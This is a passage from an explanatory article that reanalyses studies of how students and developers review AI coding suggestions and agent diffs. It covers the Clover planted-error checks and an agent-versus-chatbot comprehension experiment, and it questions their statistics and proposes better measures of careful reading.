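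*First Come First Served* (2022) tested the order of the files in a review rather than traits of the reviewers. Participants found one planted error 34 times when its file came first and 18 times when it came last. If the two groups were about the same size, reviewers caught the error about half as often when its file came last. Participants' opinions about the effect of position did not match the results.

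A coding agent's diff can cover a dozen files, so two developers who spend the same total time on it may catch different errors if they read the files in a different order.

### Clover's planted errors

In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built Clover, a VS Code add-on, to measure how critically students read code suggestions. Clover suggests one line of code at a time and logs what the user does with it. Some suggestions are planted errors, called attention checks, mixed in with ordinary ones from Google's Gemini 3 model. For example, when a student needs `count++`, which adds one to a counter, Clover might suggest `count--`, which subtracts one. A student who accepts the line fails the check, and one who rejects it passes.

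The researchers analysed data from 55 students in a first-year Java course at Temple University. The students had 60 minutes to solve the rainfall problem, a standard exercise about averaging rainfall figures, and received extra credit regardless of their results. The researchers did not warn them about the planted errors. The instructor normally prohibited generative AI in the course, so some students may have had little practice with AI suggestions.

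| What students did with a suggestion | Average per student | Students who did it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it with the Tab key and did not edit it at once | 17.1 | 45 |
| Typed it out character by character | 1.3 | 34 |
| Accepted it with Tab and edited it at once | 17.7 | 49 |
| Accepted it with Tab and deleted it at once | 0.6 | 19 |
| Ignored it | 36.3 | 55 |

Hutchison and colleagues then calculated Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, between the students' averages. The correlation is 1 if two measures put the students in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated. The approximate 95% intervals in the table are based on the sample size of 55.

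| Measures compared | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tab acceptance rate and share of planted errors accepted | 0.73 | 0.55 to 0.84 |
| Decision time and share of planted errors accepted | −0.26 | −0.49 to 0.01 |
| Decision time and task score | −0.17 | −0.42 to 0.10 |
| Decision time and number of runs | −0.47 | −0.66 to −0.22 |
| Number of runs and task score | 0.26 | −0.01 to 0.49 |

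The researchers interpret the first result cautiously, as a sign of "a potential lapse in reflective engagement", although it looks like strong evidence that students who press Tab often don't read what they accept.

### A correlation built into the measures

Part of the 0.73 association would exist no matter how carefully the students read. The Tab acceptance rate covers all suggestions, including the planted errors, so accepting a planted error raises both measures. More importantly, a student who accepts more suggestions in general will also accept more planted errors.

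The table illustrates this with invented numbers for two classes of three students. Students in the careful class accept planted errors a fifth as often as sound suggestions, while students in the careless class accept both equally often.

| Student | Sound suggestions accepted | Planted errors accepted, careful class | Planted errors accepted, careless class |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 2% | 10% |
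| Second | 40% | 8% | 40% |
| Third | 80% | 16% | 80% |

The correlation is 1 in both classes, because the student who accepts the most sound suggestions also accepts the most planted errors. It therefore can't show that one class is much better at telling sound suggestions from errors.

Students who never accepted anything with Tab probably raised the correlation further. Ten of the 55 never made a plain Tab acceptance, so they tie for the lowest rank on that measure. If those ten also accepted no planted errors and every other student accepted at least one, the correlation for the whole class would be about 0.45 even if the two measures were unrelated among the other 45.

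The 0.73 shows that students who accepted suggestions more often let a larger share of the planted errors into their programs, which matters for code quality, but not that they inspected each suggestion less carefully. A better measure of care would be the gap between a student's acceptance rates for sound suggestions and for planted errors. A student who accepts 80% of sound suggestions and 10% of planted errors is telling them apart well, while one who accepts 15% of each is not. Clover logs the two kinds of suggestion separately, so Hutchison and colleagues could calculate this gap from their existing data.

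Passing a check is also weak evidence of reading, because a student who never looks at the grey text rejects every planted error and gets a perfect score. This could be common, given how many suggestions the developers in Alakmeh's study never looked at.

### Accepted, or accepted and then edited

Students averaged 17.1 plain Tab acceptances and 17.7 acceptances followed by an edit, with similar standard deviations of 31.0 and 29.8. The researchers define these as separate events. If so, students pressed Tab about 35 times each on average and immediately edited about half of what they accepted, which seems a lot for single lines.

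Clover may have counted some events as both plain and edited acceptances, or treated ordinary typing after an acceptance as an edit. It can't have counted every edited acceptance as a plain one too, because 49 students have at least one edited acceptance and only 45 have a plain one. If the categories don't overlap, students received about 73 suggestions each and accepted 25% of them without an immediate edit. If they overlap almost completely, the figures are closer to 55 suggestions and 33%.

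Clover treats an acceptance followed by an immediate edit as a rejection, which affects who passes the check for planted errors. A student who accepts `count--` and immediately changes it to `count++` has caught the error and correctly passes. A student who accepts it and changes only the spacing should fail, but may pass if Clover registers the change as an edit. A student who accepts the line, runs the program a minute later and then fixes the error fails the check, even though the error did not stay in the program.

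### Twelve seconds for one line

The average decision time in Clover was 12.2 seconds, with student averages from 1.7 to 39.1. That is several times what Khojah's reviewers needed for a line, so students probably spent most of the 12.2 seconds on something other than reading the code. The timer stops only when the student presses Tab, types, clicks elsewhere or runs the program, so it also counts time spent rereading the task, planning the next step or talking to a neighbour.

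Hutchison and colleagues report in their abstract that longer decision times went with better performance on the planted errors. With 55 students, a correlation of −0.26 has a p-value of about 0.055, so it narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. It may also be a by-product of how often students pressed Tab. Students with a high Tab rate had shorter decision times (a correlation of −0.47) and accepted more planted errors (0.73). The partial correlation, which adjusts for the Tab rate, is:

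(−0.26 − 0.73 × −0.47) / √((1 − 0.73²) × (1 − 0.47²)) ≈ 0.14

Among students who pressed Tab equally often, the link between waiting longer and rejecting planted errors apparently disappears. It changes direction slightly, but a value of 0.14 is indistinguishable from zero in a class of this size.

The negative correlation between decision time and the number of runs is stronger, but running the program stops the decision timer, which by itself tends to shorten the times of students who run their code often. A stuck student may also stare at the screen for longer and have less code to run. Hutchison and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that some students accepted suggestions quickly and ran the program to check them. They found that students who ran their code more often also accepted more planted errors, which would fit this explanation.

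The correlation of −0.17 between decision time and task score could easily be due to chance. In their results, the researchers interpret it as a sign that students who decided faster scored higher, which fits the negative correlation. In their discussion, they say the opposite, that longer decision times went with slightly better performance.

The task score was also a crude measure. Twenty-two of the 55 students passed all 26 tests, and the class average was 10.4, so the other 33 must have passed almost none (22 × 26 / 55 = 10.4). A student with one misplaced bracket could score the same as one who had barely started. Weak correlations with such a score are poor evidence that careful reading doesn't help.

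### An agent compared with a chatbot

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, measured understanding more directly by asking students about the code they had just submitted. They randomly assigned 54 computer science students to one of two AI tools, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files and showed its changes as diffs to accept or reject. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the files and gave only short, generic snippets, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

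Students had 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board in which each player places two symbols per turn. They then answered 12 questions about their own code, mostly without seeing it, and had 20 minutes to extend the game with a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone used the chatbot for the extension. The researchers had not told them in advance about the questions or the extension.

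The students who used the agent finished the first task faster and met more of its requirements. But they answered about two thirds of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with about 85% in the chatbot group.

| Type of question | Agent | Chatbot | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which names and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.035 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | below 0.001 |
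| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.004 |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.916 |

The second row has the largest gap. Guessing would give 50%, so the agent group could barely recognise its own code. However, this question favours people who typed the code, because a developer could understand a loop well and still not remember which of two equivalent forms it took. The third row is better evidence of poorer understanding, since knowing what a function is for does not depend on remembering its wording.

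The last row is closest to what a developer needs when changing a program, and the groups scored almost the same on it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, but a score of 75% leaves room for improvement. With 27 students per group, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points, so there could still be a moderate difference in either direction.

Language models wrote the questions based on each student's own code, and the researchers found that sampled questions were similarly accurate for both groups. Differences in the code itself may still have affected how well students understood it. The JavaScript file, which contained most of the game's logic, averaged 125 lines in the agent group and 83 in the chatbot group, and agent users with shorter files understood their code better. Longer code takes more reading to understand equally well. At the speeds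 of Khojah's reviewers, reading 125 lines once would take three to seven minutes.

Nobody measured whether the agent users spent those minutes. Some said they felt no need to review the changes because they could see the finished game in a preview. The experiment therefore compares writing code with receiving it, and doesn't show how much a student would have gained from reading the agent's diffs for longer.

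### The later task without the agent

Lower comprehension did not clearly make students worse at extending their games. In a statistical model of the results, agent users met an estimated 4 percentage points more of the extension requirements, with a 95% interval from 16 points fewer to 24 points more.

Balepur and colleagues argue that two opposing effects cancelled out. Students who had used the agent started the second task with a more complete game, which in their model is associated with an advantage of about 18 points. They also understood the game less well, which is associated with a disadvantage of about 20 points. The remaining direct effect of 6 or 7 points could easily be zero.

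This explanation is plausible, but random assignment doesn't support it, because the researchers assigned students to a tool, not to a level of comprehension or a quality of starting code. Able students probably understand their code better and extend it better. The model adjusts for a background quiz on web programming, but its 12 multiple-choice questions can't capture every relevant skill. It is safer to conclude that the agent lowered comprehension scores and that its overall effect on later work without it is unknown.

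### Auto-accepted edits and comprehension

Balepur and colleagues compared the ways agent users handled proposed edits. Their tool automatically accepted edits when the student sent the next prompt. Students could use several methods during the session, so the 27 students appear 48 times in the table.

| How the student handled edits | Students | Average comprehension | Average background score |
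|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-accepted by prompting again | 6 | 62% | 60% |
| Overrode them by rejecting or editing by hand | 15 | 66% | 68% |
| Accepted all files with one click | 20 | 66% | 67% |
| Accepted each file separately | 7 | 78% | 71% |

Students who auto-accepted edits had the lowest comprehension, but they were only about 5 points behind those who accepted all files with one click, which is less than the 8 points that one of the 12 questions is worth. The larger gap is between these students and the seven who accepted files one at a time, and even those seven scored below the average of the chatbot group.

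Students who auto-accepted edits also knew less about web programming beforehand. In the researchers' regression, each extra point on the background quiz adds about half a point to the predicted comprehension score. The 11-point difference in background between the first and last rows would account for about 6 points of their 16-point difference in comprehension.

After this adjustment, the regression still predicts that a student who auto-accepted every edit would score 33 points lower on comprehension than one with the same background score who accepted every file separately. But students auto-accepted only about 5% of the time, so this prediction goes far beyond what most of them did. It also rests on six people, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

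Something other than separate approval may also have raised comprehension. For example, curiosity about the code may lead a student to click through the files, read them and do well on the questions. Researchers could test whether separate approval improves understanding by randomly requiring some agent users to approve each file and letting the others auto-accept.

The table separates the comparisons that rest on random assignment from those that do not.

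| Comparison | How the difference arose | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Agent or chatbot, and comprehension | Random assignment | Lower with the agent |
| Agent or chatbot, and extending the game | Random assignment | No clear difference |
| Comprehension and extending the game | Correlation | Better comprehension, better extension |
| Ways of accepting edits, and comprehension | Correlation | Lowest for students who auto-accepted |
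| Clover's acceptance rates, decision times and planted errors | Correlation | Strong for Tab acceptance, weak for decision time |

The understanding scores in *Beyond the Prompt* belong with the correlations, because its developers chose for themselves how long to monitor the agent.

### Two developers with the same reading time

Suppose two developers each review 20 short AI-written functions, ten of which contain one planted error each. An eye tracker records ten minutes of fixation time for each developer.

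| Invented results | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Total fixation time | 10 min | 10 min |
| Average time on a faulty function | 45 s | 30 s |
| Average time on a sound function | 15 s | 30 s |
| Faulty functions reported | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Sound functions wrongly reported | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Missed errors where the developer never fixated on the faulty line | 0 of 2 | 4 of 6 |

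Total reading time alone would make A and B look equally thorough, although A caught twice as many errors. Time per function shows that A slowed down on the functions that contained errors, while B spent the same time on every function. Gaze data help explain B's misses, because they show that B never looked at four of the six faulty lines and looked at the other two without recognising the problem. B might catch the first four by reading more of the code, but that would not help with the other two.

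A fair comparison must also count false alarms. A third developer who reported all 20 functions as faulty would find every error but be no help in deciding which code to keep. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), an experiment on reviewing in teams, provides a simple model. It measured the share of planted errors that reviewers found, the time they took and the number of false alarms.

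Ten planted errors are too few to be confident that A is better than B. If the two were equally good, a gap as large as 8 errors caught to 4, in either direction, would arise by chance about 17% of the time. Reliably distinguishing detection rates of 80% and 40% would take more than 20 planted errors per developer. The functions should also appear in a different order for each person, since reviewers may find fewer errors towards the end. The researchers would need to log test runs, since these also catch errors.

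Even with all these records, A's advantage might come from experience. To find out whether more reading would help B, the researchers would have to vary B's reading time. They could randomly allow 15 seconds for some functions and 45 for others, and compare how many errors B catches in each group.
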